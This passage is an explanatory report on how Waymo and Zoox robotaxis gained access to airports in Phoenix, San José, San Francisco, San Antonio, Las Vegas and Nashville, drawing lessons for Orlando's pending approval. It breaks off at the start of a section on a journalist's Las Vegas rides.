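The overnight terminal service made little visible difference to the number of autonomous trips, which the airport counted at 5,638 in December 2023 and 5,875 in February 2024. After terminal service opened to everyone, the monthly number rose from 10,731 in July 2024 to 28,009 in October. Autumn is busier at Sky Harbor, but commercial trips of all kinds rose by only a third between those two months. Many travellers evidently would not take a train to reach a robotaxi, so where GOAA puts the pickup point at MCO could matter almost as much as whether it approves the service.

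In December 2024, autonomous trips outnumbered taxi trips for the first time. Taxi trips fell 7% in 2024. In 2025 they fell another 19%, while ride-hailing trips with human drivers rose 6%. Waymo may have taken customers from taxis, though taxis were already in decline. The figures are mildly reassuring for the Orlando Uber driver who feared losing work to Waymo, but they don't show how many more trips Uber and Lyft would have had without Waymo.

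Growth has slowed sharply in 2026. The total number of autonomous trips in the first seven months was less than 1% higher than a year earlier. The February figure is suspect because the airport gives 22,013 trips for both taxis and autonomous cars, so somebody may have copied a number into the wrong table. From March to July, autonomous trips rose by 6%, about the same as ride-hailing trips.

In July 2026 Waymo made 33,584 trips, about 1,080 a day, which was still only 6% of commercial ground trips at an airport that handled 51.6 million passengers in 2025, according to the City of Phoenix's *Phoenix Sky Harbor sets passenger records* (2026).

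### Incidents at and near the airport

The known crashes at Sky Harbor are minor. In March 2025, a passenger car rear-ended a Waymo that had stopped in a queue at Terminal 4. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), a copy of a filing to the federal road safety agency, records no injuries.

On 30 July 2025 two Waymo cars collided at or near the airport. Waymo confirmed the crash and said neither car had passengers, according to LatestLY's *Waymo Crash in US*. The cause was still under investigation at the time. If both cars were driving themselves, this is the more troubling of the two crashes, because Waymo could not blame a human driver.

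A crash in November 2025 may also belong on the list. According to another federal filing copied by Platform Aeronaut, a Waymo with nobody in the driver's seat collided with a pickup truck while changing lanes in Phoenix. Nobody was hurt, but the Waymo needed a tow. The public version omits the location's name but describes the surroundings as an indoor structure, which would fit a covered terminal road.

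On the night of Friday 5 June 2026, an empty Waymo drove into a police perimeter near the airport during a search for an armed suspect. It circled in a parking lot for several minutes while officers shone torches into it, according to Hoodline's *Waymo Robotaxi Wanders Into Phoenix Police Manhunt Near Sky Harbor* (2026). Waymo said that the car had rerouted into the lot because the road was blocked. Rerouting would have been sensible at ordinary roadworks, but here it took the car further into the police perimeter.

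In a well-known complaint about a trip to Sky Harbor, Mike Johns filmed a Waymo that kept circling in a parking lot. This happened in Scottsdale, not at the airport, according to ABC15's *Waymo passenger gets stuck in a roundabout on way to Sky Harbor*. Waymo said the delay was five minutes and that it had refunded the fare.

The airport counted about 859,000 autonomous trips up to July 2026, so a handful of minor crashes is small relative to that total. But the record is incomplete, because the location can be hidden in federal filings and a car that only blocks a lane may never appear in them.

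### The service in late 2026

Waymo still serves both terminals and both Sky Train stations at all hours. At the terminals it uses the same areas as Uber and Lyft, according to Phoenix Sky Harbor's *Ride Share*. The airport also lists a ride-hailing pickup at its rental car centre, but doesn't list one there for autonomous vehicles.

*Uber is no longer offering Waymo rides in Phoenix* (Washenko, 2026) reported in late June that customers in Phoenix could no longer get a Waymo through Uber's app. Waymo's pause on freeway rides, which began on 11 November according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), has probably also slowed airport trips from distant suburbs.

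### How far Orlando resembles Phoenix

Phoenix is good evidence that robotaxis can work at the terminals of a very large airport without the trouble O'Shaughnessy expected. It is weaker evidence about how soon Orlando will have the same service, because Phoenix had no earlier airport to learn from, whereas GOAA can ask Phoenix's staff what went wrong and how they trained their police.

Heni Amor, a robotics researcher at Arizona State University, told Phoenix New Times that the weather was one of the main reasons for the early success of autonomous driving in the Phoenix area. Orlando gets far more rain, and its summer storms can be violent. How the cars cope with those conditions can be judged from Waymo's service on Orlando's streets, which ran through the summer of 2026, but not from its service in Phoenix.

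Sky Harbor's layout also made it easy to start cautiously. Its Sky Train stations are on city streets away from the terminals, so Waymo could carry airport passengers for a year without stopping at the terminal kerbs. MCO has an automated train between its older terminal building and the rail station beside Terminal C, but that station is well inside the airport. GOAA could still start Waymo's service there, but the cars would have to use airport roads from the first day.

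Arizona's government had long encouraged the industry. In 2015, Governor Doug Ducey ordered state agencies to "undertake any steps necessary" to support autonomous vehicles, according to Axios. Because the state, the city and the airport's owner were all in favour, Phoenix never had to settle whether an airport could turn Waymo away, a question that is still open in Florida.

Waymo had also run a driverless public service in Phoenix's eastern suburbs for two years before it took the public to the airport. Its Orlando service had been open for less than nine months when Waymo announced that it had completed the test runs. Waymo has developed its software for four years since the Phoenix airport launch, which probably makes up for much of its shorter experience in Orlando.

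Even with more software experience, Waymo needs enough cars to meet airport demand. Its chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, said of that demand in Techyes (2022), "There can be spikes". In 2023, when Phoenix passengers mostly had to use the stations, the airport averaged 96 autonomous trips a day. Waymo's Orlando fleet, estimated at just over 50 cars around September, could handle that number with about two airport trips per car each day. At Phoenix's July 2026 level, each car would have to make more than 20 airport trips a day in addition to its work in the city.

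## San José and San Francisco: permission in stages

Waymo's next two airports after Phoenix were both in the San Francisco Bay Area. San José Mineta International Airport (SJC) opened to Waymo passengers in November 2025, ten weeks after Waymo announced that it had permission to operate there. San Francisco International Airport (SFO), about 30 miles to the north, granted its permit in the same month that San José did, but did not admit paying riders until late January 2026. Waymo had not received permission even to map SFO's roads until March 2025.

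Waymo used the same technology and answered to the same state regulators at both airports, so most of the difference must come from the airports and the politics around them.

### San José: ten weeks from permit to passengers

On 4 September 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that it had permission to offer fully autonomous rides at SJC's terminals. It planned to start fully autonomous testing that autumn and to carry paying riders before the end of the year.

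According to the airport's announcement in AviationPros, *San José Mineta International Airport Set to Be the First Commercial Airport*, the permit allowed Waymo to operate commercially on airport property, but Waymo would open the service in stages, first to its own employees and then to the public. Neither announcement mentions a second approval between those stages. SJC seems to have given commercial permission before the driverless tests began, whereas in Orlando Waymo has finished its test runs and is still waiting for approval.

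SJC had probably done much of its checking before September, which would make the ten weeks only the last part of the preparation. Pena (2025), in *Waymo set to bring robotaxi services to SFO after two required safety phases*, reported that testing at SJC had gone on for months, based on an interview with the airport's director, Mookie Patel. Patel was quoted more vaguely as saying that the airport had worked with Waymo "for quite some time" to understand access to the kerb and its constraints. Patel also praised the cars for keeping to the speed limit, which suggests that some had already driven on airport roads, presumably with safety drivers.

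Public riders could use Waymo at the airport from 12 November 2025, according to San José Mineta International Airport (2025). After landing, they order a car in the app and meet it at the Ground Transportation Center in Terminal A or Terminal B. Waymo's *Taking riders further safely with freeways* (2025) calls this "curbside service". San José thus skipped the stage that lasted more than a year in Phoenix, when most airport passengers had to take a train to reach a Waymo.

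Waymo began offering freeway trips in the Bay Area on the same day, but KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* explained that not everyone would immediately see the option to ride from the South Bay to San Francisco. Neither Waymo nor the airport mentioned a similar restriction on who could be picked up at SJC.

Waymo began serving SJC and the city of San José on the same day. The first service area was mainly the central part of the city, including the shopping districts of Santana Row and Westfield Valley Fair, and Waymo planned to add downtown later. Waymo can sometimes serve an airport without first running a long public service in its city, though in this case it already had years of experience elsewhere in the region.

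SJC is also a fairly easy airport to serve. It had nearly 12 million passengers in 2024, less than a quarter of Phoenix Sky Harbor's total in 2025, and Patel credited its simple layout for Waymo's arrival. The City of San José owns and operates the airport, and Mayor Matt Mahan was enthusiastic. Mahan and Patel pointed to the Super Bowl and World Cup matches the area would host in 2026, which gave the city a good reason to have the service running by then.

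### San Francisco: a long wait to map the roads

SFO is in San Mateo County, but the City of San Francisco owns and runs it. California regulates robotaxis at the state level and leaves cities little power over them on ordinary streets. Because the city owned the airport, San Francisco politicians who were unhappy with Waymo could do much more about its access there.

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, obtained several months of emails between Waymo and SFO from 2023. Waymo had proposed phases and a timeline for passenger service. Airport officials had not agreed to them, but were willing to let a human driver map the airport's roads in a Waymo car. On 23 August, Abubakar Azam, the airport's director of landside operations, told Waymo that the mapping would go ahead and that the airport was working on permit terms.

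On 21 September, Azam wrote again to postpone it. Waymo would first have to map at least the cities around SFO and get approval from the California Public Utilities Commission to operate autonomously in San Mateo County. Airport spokesman Doug Yakel said SFO had changed its mind after assessing "the broader autonomous vehicle landscape".

Aaron Peskin, then president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, had meanwhile told airport officials about planned legislation that would make Waymo's access to SFO depend on concessions to the city. Peskin wanted Waymo to share more information, accept a limit on driverless cars in the city or its congested areas, and support changing state rules so that police could ticket the cars. "There are things we do control," Peskin told Mission Local, naming charging sites and the airport.

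The airport's conditions were reasonable, since a robotaxi needs permission to drive in San Mateo County to reach SFO. But that was already true in August, so Peskin's intervention probably had some influence on the timing. Waymo's best-known rival, Cruise, then owned by General Motors, lost its permission to run driverless cars in California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. That crash cannot explain the reversal, because it happened in early October, after Azam's second email.

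But Cruise had already damaged the reputation of driverless cars in the city. San Francisco's fire department had counted about 90 cases of autonomous vehicles interfering at emergency scenes, and about two-thirds involved Cruise. In an earlier list of 55 cases, 34 involved Cruise and 18 involved Waymo. Waymo's smaller share was still a fair reason for caution, because an airport has its own police and fire crews.

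Waymo tried again in emails described by IoT World Today's *Waymo Wants to Expand Self-Driving Taxis at San Francisco Airport*, asking for another meeting and mentioning frequent requests from its riders. Yakel said the airport would have to create a new kind of permit, as it had done for Uber and Lyft ten years earlier. The airport had been slow to admit even new kinds of taxi with human drivers. Uber started in San Francisco in 2010 but didn't get SFO's approval until 2014.

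By December 2024 the airport was making progress again. Mission Local's *Waymo rolls toward San Francisco airport showdown brewing* (2024) reported that Waymo and SFO were meeting regularly, and that the airport had proposed a permit to let companies map its public roads with up to two human-driven cars. The city's planning department had decided that the permit needed no environmental review. This was before Daniel Lurie, who later announced the permits, took office as mayor in January 2025, so he cannot take all the credit for the change.

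### What the unions wanted

The most powerful opponent was the Teamsters, a union whose members include delivery and freight drivers. In October 2024, the union asked San Francisco's Ethics Commission to investigate Waymo, alleging that several of the company's employees had met SFO officials about mapping without registering as lobbyists (Teamsters, 2024). Peter Finn, a vice president of the union, said "These things should be nowhere near an airport" and called driverless cars unsafe and bad for working families.

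Five months later, Finn thanked the mayor and the airport's director for the agreement that let Waymo into the airport. The mapping permit banned the use of autonomous vehicles to move "commercial goods" on airport property, a concession that explains much of the change. Mission Local (2025) reported that the ban was required to keep the Teamsters from fighting the deal.

The union's larger concern was parcel delivery. Companies such as UPS employ thousands of its members, while most Uber and Lyft drivers are not Teamsters. In 2024 the union backed a state bill requiring a human driver in vehicles of 10,000 pounds or more, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Mission Local had argued in December that the Teamsters were fighting at SFO mainly to slow the companies down before they turned to deliveries.

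The deal supports that interpretation, because the ban on goods does not make a passenger car safer. But it does not prove that the safety complaints were insincere. The permit allowed only mapping by human drivers, so in March 2025 Finn did not yet have to accept driverless cars at the terminals. Waymo gave up little that it needed for a taxi service.

The permit ran for 30 days from 14 March, with an option to extend it by another 30, according to *Mayor Lurie Gives Waymo Green Light to Map Roadways Around San Francisco* (San Francisco Mayor's Office, 2025). Waymo could use at most two cars at a time, could not carry members of the public, and had to give the airport tracking data. The mayor's office stressed that nobody had yet decided whether to allow passenger service.

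Lurie defended the agreement as help for tourism and the city's economic recovery. Airport director Mike Nakornkhet called the mapping a first step in a comprehensive evaluation and said customers' safety was the priority. Waymo's Nicole Gavel said SFO was at the top of many riders' wish lists. None of them directly answered the objection that robotaxis would take drivers' work.

Local governments near the airport had a different complaint. San Mateo County expected to deal with any problems on its roads but get none of the airport's fees. SFO charged $5.50 for each Uber, Lyft or similar trip, which brought in about $50 million a year. When Mission Local asked county supervisor David Canepa what the region would gain from Waymo's expansion to the airport, he said "Nothing much". He wanted the funding to be shared as well as the responsibility.

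Drivers for Uber and Lyft had the most to lose at the terminals, but the ban on goods did not protect them. On 2 March 2026, about a month after Waymo began carrying passengers at SFO, they joined a rally against the company before a Board of Supervisors hearing. *Uber and Lyft drivers join freight, delivery, and San Francisco city*, published by SEIU 1021, a union that represents many city workers, also lists Teamsters and San Francisco firefighters among the participants. The protesters wanted Waymo's cars off the road until the city had guarantees on safety, transparency, coordination with emergency services and jobs. The Teamsters' support in 2025 was therefore limited to one agreement and did not cover Waymo's business in general.

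Airport work is a particular target because it gives drivers a steady stream of customers. Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis* (August 2026) reported that the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union had asked the city and Hartsfield-Jackson airport to ban robotaxi pickups there. The union also proposed a charge of 50 cents to $1 per robotaxi ride to fund training and grants for displaced workers. Its members blamed Waymo for lower pay and longer waits between rides since June 2025. Drivers' own reports cannot show how much of the loss Waymo caused, but an airport that depends on their cars has some reason to consider their complaints.

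### The three phases at SFO

Waymo finished mapping SFO in the spring of 2025, and on 16 September the airport and the mayor announced a "Testing and Operations Pilot Permit". *Mayor Lurie Takes Key Step Toward Launching Waymo at SFO*, from the San Francisco Mayor's Office, sets out three phases, each with fewer restrictions than the last on who could be in the car.

| Phase | Driver's seat | Who could ride | Start | Needed before the next phase |
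|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety driver | No passengers | Autumn 2025 | Satisfactory tests, reviewed with the airport |
| 2 | Empty | Waymo employees and designated airport staff | 9 December 2025 | Airport's approval of paid service |
| 3 | Empty | Selected Waymo customers, who pay | 29 January 2026 | No published criteria for ending the pilot |

Waymo did not announce exactly when the first phase began, but CBS News' *Waymo service expanded to San Jose, including first commercial airport service* shows that testing at SFO was under way by 12 November.

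Airport officials met Waymo every week during this period. When Pena asked what they were examining, Yakel gave the example of how the airport would recover a car that stalled in the middle of a roadway. A successful trip to the terminal and back does not test this, so SFO had to assess Waymo's procedures and staff as well as its driving.

In the second phase, Waymo removed the safety driver. From 9 December, its employees could take fully autonomous rides to and from the airport, according to EVXL's *Waymo Launches Autonomous Employee Rides At SFO Airport* (2025). Designated airport staff could ride too, which let SFO see how the pickups worked. But employees are forgiving customers who know the app, and Waymo can ask them to travel when it suits the test, so their rides are weaker evidence of how the service copes with tired families and delayed flights.

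KQED's *Lurie gives Waymo green light to prepare for service to SFO* noted that the permit required Waymo to get further approval from airport officials before the third phase, when it would carry paying passengers. SFO gave that approval on 29 January 2026, and Waymo carried its first selected customers the same day.

Readers of Waymo's September statements could easily have thought this decision had already been made. Waymo (2025) announced a permit "allowing for commercial operations" at SFO. Eight days later, the company's lawyer Mari Davidson wrote to the state regulator that SFO had authorised Waymo to provide passenger service there under the airport's ground transportation permit. Her letter, *Notice of Waymo Operation at San Francisco International Airport* (Davidson, 2025), does not mention the phases. Both statements are defensible, since the permit did cover commercial service,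 but Waymo was still four months and one more approval away from its first paying rider at the airport.

### Kiss & Fly, the Rental Car Center and the terminals

In September 2025, Waymo planned to start at SFO's Kiss & Fly, an area where private drivers can drop people off away from the terminals. Passengers would take the AirTrain, the airport's free automated train, the rest of the way. Employees used that area in December. But when paying riders arrived in January, the airport sent them to the Rental Car Center instead.

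The move made little practical difference, because Kiss & Fly is next to the Rental Car Center and both are on the AirTrain. San Francisco International Airport's *Autonomous Rides* directs Waymo passengers to take the Blue Line to the centre and go to Island 3 at the ground-level kerb. Briefly's *Waymo begins service at SFO, but not at the terminals* says the centre is roughly ten minutes from the terminals. Neither Waymo nor the airport explained in its January announcement why the stop had moved.

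Uber and Lyft have much better locations. At San Francisco International Airport (SFO), they can drop passengers at the departures kerb of the domestic terminals and pick them up on Level 5 of the connected Domestic Garage. Waymo passengers have to allow time for the train in both directions. In Phoenix, Waymo's airport trips grew quickly only after everyone could use the terminal kerbs, so Waymo's location at SFO has probably kept many customers away.

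The investor Garry Tan, a vocal supporter of driverless cars, believes this is the purpose. In *SFO Is Trying to Bury Waymo*, he argues that the airport is protecting Uber and Lyft, which together make about 800,000 trips a month there. He points out that SFO has published no measures of success for the pilot, no date for reviewing it and no conditions for moving Waymo to the garage. The Airport Commission, which oversees SFO, could move the stop without a new law.

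Tan is right that the lack of published criteria makes it hard to tell a cautious trial from an indefinite delay. The evidence of a financial motive is weaker. The airport does earn a lot from Uber and Lyft. At $5.50 each, 800,000 trips a month would bring in about $53 million a year, close to Mission Local's figure. But the airport could charge Waymo as well, and would lose money only if Waymo paid less or discouraged people from travelling by car. A remote first stop can also be a normal precaution, since Phoenix started Waymo at train stations even though its city government and airport were keen supporters.

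In its January announcement, Waymo said that it planned to expand service from the Rental Car Center to other parts of SFO, including the terminals, and would "gradually welcome all riders over the coming months".

In May 2026, SFO's page still described the service as open to selected passengers and gave the Rental Car Center as the only stop. There seems to have been no announcement of terminal service since. On 22 October, McCarthy's *Waymo Expands Driverless Robotaxi Service to Las Vegas Airport* listed SFO among the airports Waymo serves but did not describe where its cars stop. Waymo's cars most likely still do not go to SFO's terminals, though the airport could have changed the arrangement without much publicity.

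In January, Waymo advertised that freeway access made rides to SFO and SJC more efficient. California's freeway ban of November 2026 removed that advantage. The loss is greatest for trips between San Francisco and SJC, which are about 45 miles apart.

### How long each step took

The table counts days from the announcement of each airport's permit to carry passengers. For SFO, that is the pilot permit of September 2025, which came six months after the mapping permit.

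| Days from the permit announcement to... | SJC (4 September 2025) | SFO (16 September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous employee rides | Start date not published | 84 |
| First public riders | 69 | 135 |
| All riders | 69 | More than 220; still selected riders in May 2026 |

SJC has the same number in the last two rows because neither the airport nor Waymo announced a separate stage for selected riders there.

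At SFO, 51 days passed between the first employee rides and the first paying passengers, a period that included Christmas and New Year. The same stage at SJC must have taken less than 69 days, and at most 51 if Waymo kept to its plan and waited until the official start of autumn on 22 September. Both airports therefore admitted some members of the public within about two months of Waymo's first employee rides without a safety driver.

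These figures do not measure the wait after test runs ended, which is what Orlando's travellers would like to know. Neither airport announced when it considered the tests finished. SFO may have been satisfied weeks before 29 January or only the day before, so the wait could have been anywhere from almost nothing to most of the 51 days. In Orlando, Waymo announced the end of the tests but not their beginning, so the Orlando period starts at a different point from the California ones.

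By early December 2026, less than four weeks had passed since WFTV reported that Waymo was waiting for final approval at MCO. Given the pace of approval at the Bay Area airports, that is too short a time without news to suggest a problem. If the driver's seat was empty during Orlando's test runs, they resemble SFO's second phase, which came just before paid service. They are closer to the first phase if a safety driver was aboard, and GOAA might then reasonably ask for another round of tests.

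The longest delay at SFO came before any of the steps in the table. Nearly 19 months passed between Azam's email of August 2023 and the day the mapping permit took effect, while the remaining steps, from mapping to the first paying passengers, took less than 11 months. In *Waymo is finally starting passenger trips at SFO*, Hawkins (2026) counts more than three years of "rocky negotiations" in all. Waymo has already driven its test runs at MCO, so it has probably passed the stage where San Francisco delayed it longest. But opposition can also appear late, as it did with the rally of March 2026. The experience of two city-owned airports in California doesn't show how an independent authority in Florida will respond to such opposition.

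Waymo's public dates for the two airports were fairly reliable, partly because it gave so few. It promised service at SJC by the end of 2025 and delivered it seven weeks early. For SFO, it declined to give KQED a date. Pena's report suggested that passengers might be able to ride by the end of 2025, which was a month too early. Waymo promised to admit all riders at SFO "over the coming months" but set no deadline, and more than three months later the airport still listed the service as open only to selected passengers.

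## San Antonio and Las Vegas: airports opened to driverless taxis in autumn 2026

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, began serving Harry Reid International Airport in Las Vegas on 3 September 2026, and Waymo followed in October. On 14 October, less than four weeks before the report on Orlando's test runs, Waymo began letting anyone in San Antonio order a ride, including to and from the airport.

San Antonio is a particularly useful comparison for Orlando because Waymo first carried members of the public in both cities on the same day, 24 February. Riders in San Antonio could use the airport five weeks later, while those in Orlando were still waiting for airport service after more than nine months.

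### San Antonio: invited riders first, then everyone

Waymo's service at San Antonio's airport started on Tuesday 31 March, according to KSAT (2026), a local television station. Until October it was open only to people with an invitation, because that was true of all Waymo rides in San Antonio. In its October post, Waymo called itself "the newest way" to catch a flight in the city, which makes the airport service sound brand new.

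CultureMap San Antonio's *Self-driving car service Waymo launches rides to San Antonio airport* dates Waymo's first tests in the city to May 2025 and its first employee rides to November 2025. The public service began in February with "dozens" of Jaguars, which stayed off highways and did not yet go to the airport, according to Axios' *Waymo launches driverless car service in San Antonio* (2026).

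Neither Waymo nor the city seems to have announced when testing at the airport itself began. It must have started between May 2025 and March 2026, and some of it probably took place before the public launch, since five weeks would be very little time to test at the terminals and agree on terms. If Waymo followed its usual order, its employees took driverless rides to the terminals sometime after November.

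The city's aviation department, which runs the airport, has not published the conditions it set for Waymo either. Waymo drops passengers at the terminal kerb and picks them up in the same zone as Uber and Lyft, so the city seems to have fitted it into the existing ride-hailing arrangements. This is quicker than finding a separate site, which is what San Francisco's airport did.

Jesus Saenz, the city's director of airports, said in Waymo's October post that the airport was "committed to building the airport of the future". He called the service a milestone and mentioned visitors heading downtown and residents catching early flights. He did not mention tests, fees or safety conditions, so his statement shows that the airport's management supports Waymo but not why.

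Waymo has not published the number of airport trips. It said in October that it had carried "hundreds of thousands of riders" in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa combined, a figure too broad to show how busy the airport service is.

### Why San Antonio was faster than Orlando

Everyone in Orlando could order a Waymo ride from 15 April, but nobody could take one to the airport. In San Antonio, Waymo started airport rides before it opened the service to everyone, and it kept the invitation list for another six and a half months. Evidently the company does not need to open a city to everyone before serving its airport.

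Geography may explain part of the difference. San Antonio's airport is a short drive from North Star Mall, which was already in the service area in March. In Orlando, Waymo reached the neighbourhoods near MCO only shortly before it announced the test runs. San Antonio's airport is also much smaller than MCO, so a stalled car there would hold up fewer people. Software is unlikely to explain the difference, since Waymo launched both services on the same day with the same kind of car.

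Differences between the airport operators may explain the rest. Saenz's department belongs to the city, while GOAA is a separate authority. But it is hard to tell how much of Orlando's delay came from GOAA, because nobody has said when Waymo first asked for permission to test at the airport.

Of the four cities where Waymo launched in February, only San Antonio has an announced airport service, so Orlando is not unusually slow. Airport trips were still unavailable in Dallas in August, according to FOX 4's *Waymo autonomous rides now open to public in Dallas as waitlist ends*. Dallas and San Antonio are both in Texas, so state law cannot explain why San Antonio got airport rides first.

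San Antonio also shows that Waymo can run an airport service without freeways, as it might have to at MCO. Its San Antonio passengers were already travelling to the airport on ordinary streets before the November pause.

### Zoox's vehicle and its airport trips

Zoox builds its own small, boxy vehicle instead of converting ordinary cars. It seats four people and has no driver's seat, steering wheel or pedals. Passengers put their bags on the cabin floor, according to AviationPros' *Zoox Launches First Fully Driverless Robotaxi Service at Las Vegas Airport*. Four people with large suitcases could find the cabin cramped.

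Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, so the company needs a different vehicle for any tests with a human driver. If a Zoox stalls outside a terminal, a police officer cannot get in and drive it away. Waymo's cars are easier for an airport to accept in this respect because they still have manual controls.

Zoox began offering public rides in Las Vegas in September 2025. *Amazon-owned Zoox launches free, limited public service in Las Vegas* (Mathews, 2025) reported that the rides were free because Zoox did not yet have approval to charge, and that they went only between a few approved stops. Zoox started charging on 10 August 2026 and began serving the airport just over three weeks later.

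Zoox's airport trips are still fairly limited. FOX Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* describes rides between the airport and the Las Vegas Strip, the road lined with big casino hotels. KTNV's *Zoox robotaxis now picking up and dropping off travelers* lists several resorts on the Strip, the Las Vegas Convention Center and the Sphere, a large entertainment venue. The service suits visitors staying at those resorts but is of little use to people who live in the suburbs.

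At Terminal 1, Zoox drops passengers on the departures level, next to check-in, and picks them up on Level 0, below baggage claim. At Terminal 3, it uses Level 0 for both. The airport has put up signs to these places. KTNV saw dozens of people take rides on the first day, a small test of the kerbs at such a large airport.

### What Zoox and Waymo needed permission for

Unlike Waymo, Zoox needed an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety agency, before it could charge for rides. American vehicle safety standards largely assume that a car has controls for a human driver, and Zoox's vehicle has none.

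Companies also need a permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority to offer paid robotaxi rides through what state law calls an autonomous vehicle network. According to a June notice from the agency (Nevada Transportation Authority, 2026), Waymo's application covered Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, and asked for up to 1,000 vehicles in the first 12 months. It named both Harry Reid and Henderson Executive Airport, a smaller airfield used mainly by private planes.

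Commissioners of the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) unanimously approved Waymo on 20 August, along with Tesla and a company called Aviari. The agency limited Waymo and Aviari to 1,000 vehicles each and Tesla to 5,000. The companies must document vehicle inspections, carry insurance, submit their fares before offering rides, report crashes and give local emergency services a 24-hour contact. They also need the agency's approval to change their service area, and must start operating within 120 days of receiving their permits.

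The state's approval covers Harry Reid and the area around it, but a company may not serve the airport without authorisation from its operator, the Clark County Department of Aviation. The department can therefore keep out a robotaxi company that the state has approved, whereas Florida's statute leaves open whether an airport operator has that power.

County officials have much less power over robotaxis outside the airport. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the county does not authorise robotaxis on its roads but is "directly impacted" by them, and named the fire department, business licensing and the airport among the services affected. The county was still working out how to handle robotaxis. It controls the airport, so it can set its own terms there, much as San Francisco's politicians did at theirs.

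AviationPros reports that Zoox spent several months testing and mapping around Harry Reid while working with the aviation department to meet the airport's requirements. The department does not seem to have published those requirements. James Chrisley, the county's director of aviation, said the airport had a chance to "help shape how emerging technologies can be integrated" and that he expected to learn how driverless vehicles would work alongside the airport's other transport.

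### Waymo's access to Harry Reid

When Zoox launched at the airport, it was the only robotaxi company with permission to serve it, and it remained so for about seven weeks. In its first announcement about Las Vegas, Waymo had said only that it was working to "eventually serve the airport". By 22 October, McCarthy reported that Waymo was serving it.

Waymo's passengers board in zones for autonomous vehicles on the ground level of Terminals 1 and 3. They can travel anywhere in Waymo's 24-square-mile service area, including downtown and the main resort districts, so Waymo offers a wider choice of destinations than Zoox. Waymo says on its help page that it is starting the service with a limited number of riders and will gradually admit the rest.

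The airport opened to Waymo about nine weeks after the state's approval and less than two months after Waymo carried its first public riders in the city. The county had already worked through the practical questions with Zoox, which may have helped. GOAA has not been able to do the same, because no robotaxi company has announced a service at MCO.

Clark County also authorised robotaxi companies one at a time, first Zoox and then Waymo, and requires each further company to apply separately. It did not wait to settle one set of rules for all robotaxis. Such a wait is a possible cause of the delay in Orlando.

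### Airports Waymo serves in December 2026

Waymo has announced service at six commercial airports. The newest besides Las Vegas is Nashville. Waymo's help page now lists a stop at the Nashville airport's Terminal Garage 2, again for a limited number of riders at first.

| Airport | Where passengers get in and out | Who can ride |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix Sky Harbor | Kerbs at Terminals 3 and 4, and two Sky Train stations | Everyone |
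| San José Mineta | Ground Transportation Center at Terminals A and B | Everyone |
| San Francisco | Rental Car Center, reached by train from the terminals | Selected riders, as of May 2026 |
| San Antonio | Drop-off at the terminal kerb, pickup in the Uber and Lyft zone | Everyone |
| Nashville | Terminal Garage 2 | Limited number at first |
| Harry Reid, Las Vegas | Ground-level zones at Terminals 1 and 3 | Limited number at first |

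San Francisco is the only one of the six airports where every Waymo passenger has to take a train to the terminals, and none of the others relies on a remote car park. MCO's passengers can so reasonably hope for a stop at a terminal or in an adjacent garage, though GOAA could still choose somewhere less convenient.

Nashville may be the best guide to how GOAA will act, because its airport has its own authority, as Orlando's does. Cities run the airports in Phoenix, San José, San Francisco and San Antonio, and a county runs Harry Reid. Waymo said in June that it hoped to serve Nashville's airport "in the near future", and it did so within about five months. A similar wait in Orlando, counted from the November report, would end by April 2027. The comparison is rough because Waymo had not said that its Nashville tests were finished, and the two authorities operate under different state laws.

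### Airports it does not yet serve

Ten of Waymo's 15 service cities have no announced airport service. Waymo has described its progress at only two of the airports below.

| Airport | Latest known position |
|---|---|
| Orlando International | Test runs complete, waiting for final approval |
| Dallas Love Field | Fully autonomous tests at the terminals in August 2026 |
| Dallas Fort Worth | No service announced |
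| Houston's Bush Intercontinental and Hobby | No service announced |
| Los Angeles International | Not served in January 2026, no opening announced since |
| Miami International | No service announced |
| Tampa International | No service announced |
| San Diego International | No service announced |
| Denver International | No service announced |
| Austin-Bergstrom | No service announced |
| Hartsfield-Jackson Atlanta | No service announced; a drivers' union has asked for a ban on pickups |

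Oakland's airport, in the San Francisco Bay Area, also has no announced service. Los Angeles is the most striking absence because Waymo has one of its largest fleets there. In January, Electrek called airports a notable gap in Waymo's coverage.

Waymo does not seem to have explained most of these gaps, but distance is probably one reason. The Denver, Dallas Fort Worth and Bush Intercontinental airports are far from their city centres, and trips there would be slow while Waymo keeps its cars off freeways. Distance cannot explain the gaps in San Diego and Tampa, whose airports are close to downtown, but Waymo's service in both cities began only in September. Waymo's October post mentioned airport rides only in San Antonio.

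With no announced service in Miami or Tampa, MCO could become the first Florida airport to admit Waymo. GOAA would then have no Florida precedent for what to charge a robotaxi company or how much control the state's statute leaves to an airport.

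## Las Vegas: what a journalist's rides showed

Kuhn Von Kuhnenfeld took several Waymo rides in Las Vegas in early November 2026, when the service was less than two months old. At the end of one trip, the van pulled into a parking lot to let him out and got in another driver's way. His article describes this drop-off closely, which makes it useful for judging the plans for MCO.

### A public service with a guest list

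Waymo announced in November 2025 that it would open in Las Vegas "next summer", and it did so on 14 September 2026, about a week before summer officially ended. It already knew the city from regular visits over the years, so it may need more than ten months to go from announcement to opening in an unfamiliar place.

The launch area ran north from Boulder Junction along the Strip to Sahara Avenue, and from Spring Valley in the west to Winchester in the east, according to Carscoops' *The City That Never Sleeps Now Has Taxi Drivers That Don't Need* (2026). Mayor Shelley Berkley welcomed the cars to "our municipal streets", although most of this area, including the Strip, is outside the city limits and under Clark County's jurisdiction. The launch area did not include downtown, which is north of Sahara Avenue, though some later descriptions of the service do.

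Herger (2026), in *Waymo Launches Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*, wrote on opening day that the cars were available to the general public. *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*, a Reuters story published by KSL, used the same phrase but said that Waymo would invite riders and start with a few dozen vehicles. More than 100,000 people had expressed interest. Residents and visitors could join the list in the app, but in November they still needed an invitation.

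Electrek's report on the September openings in Denver, San Diego and Tampa was similarly confusing. It said that "now anyone can hail a ride" but also that Waymo would let people in gradually. In these launch reports, "public" means only that passengers do not have to work for Waymo, so an announcement of public rides at MCO may not mean that every traveller can book one immediately.

### The Ojai

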